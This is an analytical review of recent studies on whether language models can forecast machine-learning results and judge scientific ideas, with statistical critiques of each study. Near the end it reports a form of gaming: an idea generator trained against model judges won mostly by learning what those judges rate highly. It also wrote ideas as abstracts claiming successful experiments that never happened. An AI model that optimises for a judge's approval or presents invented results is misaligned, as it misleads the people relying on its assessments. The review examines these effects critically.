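Choosing between two ideas doesn't show whether the better one is worth a week of computing. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore asked five recent models to predict how much each of 288 ideas would change a score, and analyzed 269 of them. The ideas were changes to programs for eight tasks from past data-science competitions. Half were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The measure *R*² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, where 1 is perfect.

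| Model | *R*² | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that all the models underestimate large changes. But any imperfect forecaster will seem to do so in hindsight, because the largest outcomes are partly luck. A laboratory choosing between ideas has only the predictions, so it needs to know how much the real change rises with the predicted change. The last column gives that slope, which can be calculated from the published figures because the two slopes multiply to *R*². For every extra unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the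 real change was on average only 0.80 units larger. So a laboratory that picks the ideas with the highest predicted gains should expect somewhat smaller gains than predicted.

The models did not favour their own ideas, which is reassuring for systems in which one model both proposes and selects. However, the test was easier than ordinary selection in one respect, because telling a likely improvement from a change meant to do harm is simpler than ranking ideas that were all meant to help. There was also no human comparison.

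Records of past experiments seem to help more than a better model does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, and had Claude Opus 5 predict the gain from changes it had not seen tried. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with results from the same setting. In a comparison of 13 models in one of these settings, the weakest model with records (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.62), while raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum only increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65.

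Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a partly different group of five settings. They can also mislead a judge that relies on similarity to past experiments. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model during training. A simple program that looked up the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. But the model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

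## Likely to be true or worth adopting: scientists' ratings compared with models' ratings

A laboratory can often test a machine-learning idea within days, but a hypothesis about cell biology or schooling may take years. Studies in those fields therefore tend to compare a model's scores with scientists' opinions rather than with results. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made an unusually large comparison of this kind in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They asked scientists both how likely each hypothesis was to be true and whether they would study it, so their data also show how far experts themselves distinguish plausibility from promise.

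### Hypotheses sent to the authors of the original papers

The team started with 121,640 recent preprints, papers posted online before formal review. Of these, 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. In one example from Bao and colleagues, the puzzle is why borrowers repay loans more often when a whole group is liable for each member's debt, and the human hypothesis is that group members watch and put pressure on one another. Twenty-six language models then read the puzzles and background, but not the human hypotheses, and proposed their own.

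The researchers invited 112,101 authors to each rate five of these hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be as different as possible. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled the other authors in academic age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, though people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

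Each set contains scores from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, plus a rating of willingness to adopt the hypothesis. A hypothesis was feasible if it had measurable variables and the scientist could picture an experiment to test it, so a ten-year trial could score high. Probability meant how believable the hypothesis sounded, and the instructions added that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", which is close to a definition of plausibility. For adoption, the survey asked how likely the scientist would be to study the hypothesis for a new paper, which is closer to promise, but it also told scientists that their answer could express their view of overall quality.

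### What made scientists want to pursue an idea

Some scientists give high marks to everything, so Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average across the five hypotheses. When a scientist rated a hypothesis one point more probable than their average, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point of novelty added 0.12. So if a scientist rates hypothesis X three points more novel than hypothesis Y but two points less probable, they will tend to prefer Y, because the expected difference in willingness to adopt is 3 × 0.12 − 2 × 0.31 = −0.26.

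The weights were similar across fields:

| Field | Probability | Feasibility | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Chemistry | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Biology | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Medicine | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Only the weight scientists gave to probability differed reliably between fields, and it was higher in biology and medicine than in social science. Bao and colleagues conclude that social scientists tolerate more risk, and suggest that failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. The difference is small, though, and even social scientists gave probability twice the weight of novelty.

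Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, but a realistic increase in resemblance affected adoption less than one extra point of probability did. Bao and colleagues call resemblance the strongest single driver of adoption because its weight is 1.28, but that weight is for a whole unit of text similarity, roughly the difference between an unrelated text and an identical one. A more realistic increase of 0.1 adds 0.13 to adoption directly. It also goes with ratings 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and 0.32 lower for novelty. Including these at the weights above brings the total to about 0.23.

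Willingness to adopt a hypothesis also depended on the scientist. In social science, the most cited researchers gave adoption scores about 0.51 points lower than the least cited did, after allowing for their ratings of quality. The difference was only 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine. Seniority made no clear difference to ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability, so senior social scientists were apparently less willing to work on hypotheses that they rated much as their junior colleagues did.

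### Caution, good sense or confusion

Bao and colleagues interpret the large weight on probability as aversion to risk. It could also be good sense, provided that the hypotheses would be about equally valuable if true. The survey didn't include ratings of their value, though its description of the highest novelty score mentions impactful implications, or of the cost of testing them. Without those ratings, we can't tell how much weight scientists should have given to probability.

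The probability scale makes this harder to settle. A score of 1 describes a hypothesis that is incoherent or very likely false, a 5 an even chance, and a 9 one that is highly likely to be true even without a test. It makes sense to prefer a 5 to a 1, but preferring a 9 to a 5 is more doubtful, because scientists learn little from a test when the answer is nearly certain. One simple measure of the uncertainty a test could remove is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the hypothesis is true. It falls from 0.25 at an even chance to 0.09 at a probability of 0.9. The scientists would look sensible if adoption rose until the middle of the scale and then levelled off, but cautious or confused if it kept rising to 9. Bao and colleagues fitted one slope to the whole scale, which can't distinguish these cases.

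Still, the scientists treated "likely to be true" and "worth studying" as different questions. The three quality ratings and the resemblance to their own ideas explained only about 30% of the variation in adoption among each scientist's five hypotheses. Random variation in the ratings accounts for some of the rest, and interest, expected value and cost probably do too.

The weights are also very different from those in the study by Si and colleagues, where language-processing experts' overall scores depended most on novelty. Those experts were reviewing other people's proposals, whereas these scientists were asked about their own next paper. People may well admire novelty in a review but want better odds of success when they would be spending their own time. This is only one possible explanation, because the fields and rating forms also differed.

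### How close the model judges came

Bao and colleagues gave the same definitions and scales to three model judges from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. Deep Research did best. Showing the judges the scientist's own hypotheses helped in most cases but made Deep Research worse at judging novelty.

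All three judges also scored ideas mostly in the upper middle of the scale. Telling them to give a 1 or a 9 where an idea deserved it raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

The models matched the scientists' ratings most closely on probability of truth. A plausible reason is that training on huge amounts of text gives a model plenty of practice with what sounds believable. But the match may also overstate the models' judgment. The authors had already studied these puzzles, so some of their probability ratings reflect results they knew, and a model with web access could have found the preprint.

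A second test used up to 5,000 pairs of hypotheses with no tied ratings. The judges had to pick the hypothesis in each pair that a scientist had rated higher, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing the two directly.

| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct comparison | 53% | 58% | 60% |
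| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Direct comparison | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Direct comparison | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The separate scores look worse than guessing mainly because the judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, and a tie counted as an error. Direct comparison allowed no ties, but Bao and colleagues distrust its results because the answers changed substantially when they swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

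Bao and colleagues use a human benchmark of 61%, which is how often two reviewers preferred the same paper of a pair, based on reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. They say that existing automated judges fall short of this figure. That is true of the separate scores, but Deep Research reached 61% on two of the three qualities in direct comparison.

The benchmark also puts the correlation of 0.35 in a better light. If two sets of scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution and have a correlation of *r*, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

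½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

The best model judge's 61% agreement with a scientist corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, which is about how well two conference reviewers agree with each other. Reviewers may agree less about untested hypotheses, since Si and colleagues found much lower agreement on ideas than on finished papers. The survey had only one human rater per hypothesis, so it didn't measure how well two scientists agree.

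### Training a judge on scientists' preferences

Bao and colleagues then trained their own judge, a *reward model*. A reward model reads a text and returns a number, and its training consists of pairs in which a person preferred one text to the other. They used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and gave it a separate output for each of the three qualities. In the standard Bradley–Terry method, the probability that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends only on the difference between their scores:

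P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the model scores A one point above B, it predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns higher probability to the choices people made.

The researchers added a margin, so that the model must separate two scores by more when the scientist's preference is stronger. Suppose a scientist gave A a 7 for novelty and B a 4. At the full setting, training subtracts this gap of 3 from the difference between the model's scores. If the model scores A one point above B, the result is −2, which corresponds to a probability of only 12%. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart.

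The researchers used only four of the ten possible pairs of each scientist's five hypotheses, matching the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. When they used all ten, the model got nearly 90% of its training pairs right but under 60% of new ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

On hypotheses rated by scientists outside the training data, the biology version was right on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version was right on 64%, 62% and 67%. Three leading general-purpose reward models scored between 47% and 55%. The biology version outscored Deep Research in direct comparison by about 8 points on novelty, 3 on feasibility and 6 on probability, although the pairs were not all the same.

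Some of this accuracy may come from resemblance to the scientist's own hypotheses, which were also in the reward model's input. Hypotheses that resemble them more tend to get higher probability ratings and lower novelty ratings, so a program that measured only this resemblance might do better than chance on both. The simple novelty measures that Bao and colleagues tested mostly compared a hypothesis with the puzzle and background instead, and all of them performed near chance.

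The reward model predicts scientists' opinions, so it will also reproduce their mistakes. If a laboratory combined the model's three outputs using the scientists' own adoption weights, probability would dominate, and the system would favour ideas that sound likely. A laboratory looking for long shots would have to choose different weights and add its own estimate of what success would be worth.

### What joint training says about separate qualities

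Bao and colleagues also trained versions on one quality at a time. Averaged over the four fields, the accuracies were:

| Trained on | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three qualities | 62.7% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| Novelty only | 63.8% | 45.2% | 49.0% |
| Feasibility only | 48.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Probability only | 57.9% | 44.5% | 65.2% |

Training on all three qualities together barely reduced accuracy. Bao and colleagues conclude from this that the qualities are separable in expert judgment, but that doesn't follow. If scientists had given each idea the same mark for all three, joint training would not have reduced accuracy either, because all three outputs would have had the same target.

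The low accuracies on the other qualities look like better evidence. If novelty and feasibility were one rating, a model trained only on novelty should predict feasibility almost as well as novelty. Its accuracy on feasibility was only 45.2%, though its feasibility output may never have been trained, in which case a result near 50% means little. Another problem is that a real relation between two ratings should show up about equally in both directions, but the model trained only on probability scored 57.9% on novelty, while the model trained only on novelty scored 49.0% on probability.

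The adoption analysis gives stronger evidence that scientists distinguish the three qualities. When two ratings are nearly identical, a regression can't separate their effects, and their weights have large standard errors. The weights were 0.12, 0.13 and 0.31, each with a standard error of only 0.006, so the three ratings must often have varied independently. Resemblance to the scientist's own idea also lowered the novelty rating while raising the other two, which couldn't happen if all three were the same rating repeated. Scientists therefore probably do distinguish the qualities, although there could still be a moderate halo effect. This evidence doesn't show whether the three scores from a judge such as Gemini are equally distinct.

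### Two studies that found closer agreement

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) report much higher correlations in *IdeaScientist*. Their system writes machine-learning proposals by borrowing mechanisms from other fields. To check whether model judges could score such proposals, they had two experts rate 50 proposals from nine systems on seven qualities, including clarity, soundness and impact. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 on average, and the three best model judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reasonable substitute for experts.

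Their comparison slightly favours the models, because an average of two experts contains less noise than one expert and is easier to agree with. A third expert as good as the first two should correlate with their average at

0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) = 0.63

By the same arithmetic, the best judges' ratings would correlate with a single expert's at about 0.45 to 0.52. This range is the fair comparison for the maximum of 0.35 in the survey by Bao and colleagues, where each hypothesis had one rater.

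The range of quality matters even more than averaging. Suppose a judge and an expert each rate the true quality of an idea plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Their correlation then depends on how much the ideas differ:

| Variance of true quality | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the average of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

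The judge is equally skilled in every row. The hypotheses in the survey probably belong near the top of the table, because all five answered the same puzzle. Proposals from nine systems on different problems are likely to vary more. But this explanation also has limits, because the systems' average quality scores on the Qwen3.6-27B base model ranged only from 73.9 to 80.4 out of 100, although one system on another base model scored 52.9.

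The 5,259 people in the survey each used the scale in their own way, and differences in how harshly they rated could also have lowered the correlations. These differences can't be the main reason, because they cancel out when the same scientist rated both hypotheses in a pair. When the judges compared such pairs directly, they still got only 53% to 61% of them right.

The two studies' results probably also differ because they rated different qualities. A reader can judge from the text alone whether a long proposal is clear, specific and relevant, but not whether a two-sentence hypothesis about cells is true. Liu and colleagues also used newer models as judges. Their sample was small, and with only 50 proposals, a correlation of 0.55 has a plausible range of roughly 0.32 to 0.72, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

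The judges agreed more with one another than with the experts. Each judge's scores correlated at 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four. Some of this higher agreement comes from averaging four judges instead of two experts, but shared habits probably contribute. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The other favourable result comes from LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark that Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*. More than 40 models each received a single scientific keyword and had to propose an idea in at most 100 words. At least three model judges scored every idea for originality, feasibility and clarity, and the benchmark averaged their scores. The scores differed between qualities. For example, ideas from the reasoning version of Claude 3.7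 Sonnet averaged 8.06 out of 10 for originality, the highest of any model, but only 5.70 for feasibility.

To check the model judges, Ruan and colleagues asked experts in partial differential equations to rate 22 ideas from their field. They describe the agreement between the experts and the models as encouraging, especially on originality. With only 22 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Results from one field also provide little evidence about the other 21 in the benchmark.

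Scores in the full LiveIdeaBench set also range widely, from close to 1 to 8.7, and the lowest-scoring responses are not ideas at all. One was just a request to see the idea the model was supposed to evaluate. Suppose a sample contains 20 real ideas and two such non-answers. A judge and an expert both give the non-answers a 1, and their scores for the real ideas average around 7 with a standard deviation of 1 but are uncorrelated. The correlation across all 22 is then 0.77, even though the judge is useless for choosing among the real ideas. Nothing indicates that the experts' sample contained non-answers, but a correlation from this kind of material means little unless the range of scores is also known. Ruan and colleagues warn that their judges' scores may be inflated and compressed, and advise readers to rely on relative rankings.

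### The same idea, rated twice

All these comparisons treat an expert's rating as fixed over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this assumption with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher rated six model-written ideas and one idea from a recent paper close to their field. Typically about three weeks later, they rated another six model-written ideas and the same idea from the paper, without being warned that it would be repeated.

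The evidence that standards drift upward is weak. The average overall score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so this may be chance. In a separate group of 24 researchers who rated all seven ideas twice, scores rose by only 0.13 points, which may also be chance.

The evidence for inconsistency is stronger. Agreement between researchers' first and second overall scores was 0.586, where 1 means identical ratings. A researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. Ratings of originality were about as consistent as the overall score (0.60), but ratings of clarity were much less so (0.28), even though clarity had one of the largest weights in the overall score, above originality. The weights did not change detectably between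 the two rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also adjusted a model judge to match first-round ratings and let it choose the ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, and they concluded that the improvement had been temporary. But the range around that figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain is still possible. The test was also weak, because on average nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both rounds. It shows that a gain of 0.29 points is too small to count as progress without a repeated idea for comparison, but it doesn't show that the adjustment failed.

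A general upward drift in ratings would do little harm to a reward model like the one Bao and colleagues trained. It learns from pairs of hypotheses that one scientist rated in one sitting, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out. But a judge trained to reproduce the scores would learn whatever level the raters were using at the time.

Inconsistency in the scientists' ratings affects both kinds of judge, because it puts some training pairs in the wrong order and limits the accuracy any judge can reach. If the Duke figure of 0.586 held for the scientists in the larger survey, the formula for pairs implies that a scientist who repeated the ratings would order about 70% of pairs the same way. The reward model's 69% on novelty in biology is close to that. A model that knew the scientist's stable opinion perfectly would match about 78% of the original choices. These estimates are rough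 because the two studies asked different people different questions, and excluding ties probably raises the real limits somewhat.

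## Expected impact: forecasts checked against later research

Scientists' ratings are inconsistent, so some researchers instead compare ideas with what the field later published. In a *time-split test*, a model proposes ideas using only literature from before a chosen date, and a program then looks for similar work among papers from after that date. The later papers already exist, so researchers don't have to wait for results. But the test is fair only if the model was not trained on those papers, and its training data are much harder to control than the papers in its prompt.

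### Two hundred ideas and 27,589 later papers

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) checked a model judge's scores with a time-split test, using June 2023 as the dividing date. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, it read an earlier paper, searched for related ones, picked out an open problem and proposed a method. For the other half, it saw only the topic's name. The later literature consisted of 27,589 papers on the same topics, from June 2023 to December 2025.

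A program turned each idea, and the title and abstract of each later paper, into an embedding, then found the 20 papers most similar to each idea. A paper counted as a match if its similarity was at least 0.96. This sounds strict, but texts about AI nearly all score between 0.91 and 0.98 on this measure. Each paper in the pool also had an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × (normalised citations) + 0.4 × (1 for a leading conference, otherwise 0)

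Normalised citations run from 0 for the least-cited paper in the pool to 1 for the most-cited. An idea's later-impact score is the highest impact among its matches, or 0 if it has no matches.

One idea proposed an adapter, a small add-on that gives users more control over an image generator. Its similarity to a later paper, IP-Adapter, was 0.977, so the two matched. IP-Adapter had 1,397 citations. Suppose the most-cited paper in the pool had 5,000, the least-cited had none, and IP-Adapter earned no conference bonus. Its impact would be 0.6 × 1,397 / 5,000 = 0.17. If the idea also matched a conference paper with only 10 citations, that paper's impact would be 0.6 × 10 / 5,000 + 0.4 = 0.40, and the idea would score 0.40 because of the less-cited paper.

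The real scores also depended mostly on the conference bonus. About 8% of the pool appeared at leading conferences, so the bonus alone contributes 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 to the average impact. The reported average was 0.03, so citations added almost nothing for a typical paper.

### The judge's scores came apart

Ideas from the generator with retrieval had an average later-impact score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for ideas from the generator without it. At least one later paper matched 81% of the first group and 42% of the second. The judge, Qwen3-32B, rated every idea three times on four scales from 1 to 10, without seeing the later papers:

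| Judge's score | Mean, with retrieval | Mean, without | Rank correlation with later impact, with retrieval | Rank correlation, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Overall | 7.44 | 7.40 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The judge gave the two generators similar overall scores, but it rated one generator's ideas higher on novelty and impact and the other's higher on feasibility. These differences nearly cancel out in a simple average of the three separate scores, which is 7.41 with retrieval and 7.46 without, so the overall score behaved much like an average. A laboratory that chose a generator by its overall score alone would miss these differences.

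This is evidence that the scores don't all reflect only a single impression. If novelty and feasibility were the same score repeated, they would have the same correlation with later impact, but their correlations have opposite signs. There could still be a strong halo effect, because two scores that correlate with later impact at −0.29 and +0.25 can correlate with each other at up to about 0.85. Novelty and expected impact also moved together in every comparison, so both may have followed a single impression of how ambitious an idea sounded.

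The judge's overall score was no better than chance at identifying which individual ideas would have more impact later. Jiang sorted the 200 ideas into high and low on each measure, and the overall score agreed with later impact on 104 of them. Two unrelated measures with the same proportions of high and low would agree on about 107. One idea that the judge is said to have underrated, a way to make image generation cheaper, scored 7.33, while the adapter idea that both measures favoured scored 7.67. Each idea received three ratings, so a one-point difference in a single rating would account for that gap.

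The correlations are also uncertain. Jiang tested eight, and only the −0.29 for novelty would remain significant after the usual correction for testing so many. None of the correlations for the generator without retrieval was significant, though those for novelty and impact were also negative. More than half of that generator's ideas had a later-impact score of zero, which left less variation to predict. The differences between the generators could be due to chance.

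### Anticipating research or resembling it

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The negative correlation between novelty ratings and scores can't establish this, because the scoring method partly creates it. An idea scores well by resembling published papers, and an original idea will usually resemble fewer of them. Even a perfect judge of novelty might therefore produce a negative correlation. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity but considers it acceptable for measuring whether ideas anticipate real research.

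The negative correlation for expected impact is harder to dismiss, since that score was supposed to predict influence. But a grand, loosely worded proposal may fail to match because it isn't worded like an abstract. The judge gave an overall score of 8.0 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning multi-agent systems, but the proposal matched no paper. The idea may have been empty, the 30 months may have been too short, or the relevant papers may lie outside the pool. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), which compares generated ideas with selected conference papers, also notes that an unmatched idea may still be a valid direction.

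The advantage of the generator with retrieval can also be explained by its number of matches. Its ideas averaged 9.0 matches, compared with 3.3 for the others, and each idea is scored by its best match. If those averages include ideas with no match, the ideas that matched anything had about 11 matches with retrieval and 8 without. If the matches were a random sample of the pool, 11 papers would include at least one from a leading conference 1 − 0.92¹¹ = 60% of the time, and 8 would do so 49% of the time. Multiplying by the shares of ideas with any match (0.81 and 0.42) gives average scores of roughly 0.81 × 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.19 and 0.42 × 0.49 × 0.4 = 0.08. Their ratio is 2.4, close to the actual 2.5, so there is little sign that the retrieval ideas resembled better papers rather than just more of them.

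These ideas may also have resembled more of the earlier papers. An idea built from the details of a real paper will use its field's vocabulary, which the next year's abstracts will also use. Matching the same ideas against papers from before June 2023 would show how much of their resemblance to later papers was specific to those papers.

Both generators used Llama 3.3, whose training data run to December 2023, six months past the dividing date. Jiang calls this gap a safety margin, but it means the training data could have included papers from the first six months of the period the model was supposed to anticipate, such as IP-Adapter, which came out in August 2023. Papers from those months had also had the longest time to collect citations and reach a conference, and the formula doesn't adjust for a paper's age. Because both generators used the same model, a leak would not necessarily explain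 the difference between them, but it weakens the claim that either one anticipated later research.

The threshold affects the size of the result but not its direction. The generator with retrieval scored 1.1 times as high as the other at a threshold of 0.93 and 3.8 times as high at 0.965. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two strongly, so the ratio of 2.5 at that threshold is no more meaningful than the ratios at other thresholds. The study also used only one judge and one embedding model.

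### Vague ideas can lose or win

In that study, vague ideas tended to match nothing, but a larger time-split test found the opposite. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 624 rounds, covering 52 machine-learning topics at twelve monthly dates. In each round, models read the recent literature and proposed five ideas. For each idea, a program retrieved the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. A model judge then scored how well each paper matched the idea's problem, method and specific details, and classified it as a match or not.

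When the models worked from a one-paragraph summary of the literature, Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 94.9% of rounds, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4.1. Such a small model is unlikely to be much better at foreseeing research. Li and colleagues had another model rate how general the ideas were without seeing later papers, and it consistently rated Qwen's as broader. Across 832 ideas, the share with a match rose from 20.5% among the most specific to 40.6% among the most general. Li and colleagues caution that differences between models and topics may contribute to this pattern.

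Whether a vague idea counts as a match for later research seems to depend on the matching method. A similarity threshold can reject the idea because no abstract is worded like it, while a judge can accept it because many papers fit it. Neither result is much evidence of whether the idea was worth pursuing.

Human judgments aren't a firm standard for matching either. In an earlier study by Li and colleagues, eight annotators judged whether papers matched ideas, and their agreement on the pairs they shared was 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results also changed with the model used as judge. One system had a match in 54.5% of rounds with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 29.6% with Qwen3.5-9B. In 72 rounds, every Qwen judgment failed for technical reasons, but counting all of those rounds as matches would close less than half of the gap.

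A similar score can also serve as a training goal. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers, then scored each new proposal by its similarity to the 2025 paper it most resembled. Training raised the score of a model with 14 billion parameters from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. Experts also preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's more often than the reverse. When they compared its proposals with ones derived from published papers, they preferred each kind 25 times, with 10 ties. Training for resemblance to future work may therefore have improved the proposals in experts' judgment.

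But each test began with a research question taken from one of the later papers, so the model was given a problem that somebody would soon publish on. The untrained model scored 62.6 with the question alone, almost as high as with the earlier literature added, but only 51.3 with the literature alone. Wang and colleagues warn that their score favours mainstream and incremental directions and can penalise an original proposal that nobody takes up.

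### Learning from citations

A judge can learn which papers later became influential, instead of looking for a paper that resembles an idea. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and measure impact by citations. Their approach resembles training on scientists' ratings, except that the preferences come from the citation record.

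The dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them from physics. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time. The more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 100 and 75 citations would not qualify, because the lead of 25 is only 25% of 100. The model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations. Training rewarded it for correct answers.

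The tests again required the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. These are the results for the main model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the same fields and years as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training data end | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| All fields, after training on computer science only | 69.7% | 76.4% |
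| Biology, absent from the training data | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The trained judge beat every general model in the comparison, including GPT-5.4. Its accuracy carried over well to later years and less well to other fields. The gain in biology was nine more correct answers out of 160. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9% accuracy. Its starting score was far below 25%, which means that it nearly always chose by position before training, and much of the gain came from no longer doing so.

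These figures come from a very different task than the time-split test by Jiang, so they don't necessarily contradict the negative correlation found there between judged impact and later impact. The citation judge compares finished papers, whose abstracts can describe results, new software or a well-known model. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32. Choosing between two untested ideas from one generator is much harder.

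### What the citation judge looks for

The judge's written reasons suggest that it relies partly on fame, which could let it choose correctly without assessing the idea. In one pair from July 2025, it chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a system for extracting information from text. It described the report as closer to a product announcement than a research paper, but chose it for its "brand power", scope and immediate impact. The choice was correct, because the Gemini report had more citations. In an older pair, the judge favoured a software library and stated how many citations the library already had.

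Memory can't explain all of the judge's success, because training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the judge's base model was released. Tong and colleagues also tested 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs with closely similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on both sets, so the judge had learned more than which authors and broad topics are popular. The papers in these pairs could still differ in publicity or in how fashionable their methods were.

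The judge also improved at predicting two measures other than citations. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 88.5% on reviewers' scores for conference papers, and from 78.1% to 86.3% on an index of attention from news and social media. The improvement on reviewers' scores suggests that it had learned something about quality, while the improvement on the attention index suggests that it had also learned something about visibility.

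Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that comparing papers with different aims makes a judge sensitive to popular topics and to wording. Their judge is given a research goal and an idea for reaching it, without the paper's results, and predicts the paper's citations per year on a five-level scale. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

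Removing the results is an improvement, but adding the goal doesn't solve the problem of popular topics. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the judge could learn which goals attract many citations and make little use of the idea. The five levels adjust for a paper's age but not its field, which makes this shortcut more effective. A test with the goal alone, or with several ideas for one goal, would show how much the judge relies on the goal.

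### Training a generator to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. After training, a majority of three leading models preferred the generator's ideas to those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons.

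Most of this gain did not depend on citations. A generator trained with a judge that had no citation training still won 73.0% of comparisons. Equally good generators would each win 50%, so the untrained judge accounted for 23 of the 31.5 points gained, or about 73% of the gain. On papers from later in the year, it accounted for 62%. Citation training added something, but a generator can evidently win these votes largely by learning to produce what language models rate highly.

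Nobody carried out the ideas, a limit that Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The generator writes each idea as the abstract of a finished paper, including successful experiments that never took place, and the voting models predict which abstract would gather more citations. One model favoured an idea partly because it was "better-branded". The three models together predicted the citations of real papers with 84.4% accuracy, but that accuracy may not carry over to the generated ideas, because the results in real abstracts usually come from real experiments.

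Kale and colleagues also trained a generator against their judge, and all three models that assessed its ideas rated them better than the untrained model's. But the assessors disagreed widely about how many ideas had impact. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many of the ideas would influence anyone.

### Promise or popularity

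Citations are relevant to promise because an idea that nobody uses has had little visible effect on later research. But they also depend on how many people work on a topic and how well known the authors are. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting science, gives models information about the research team and its earlier work when they predict citations. That is sensible for a forecast, but a judge that relies on this information may value the same idea differently when a famous laboratory proposes it.

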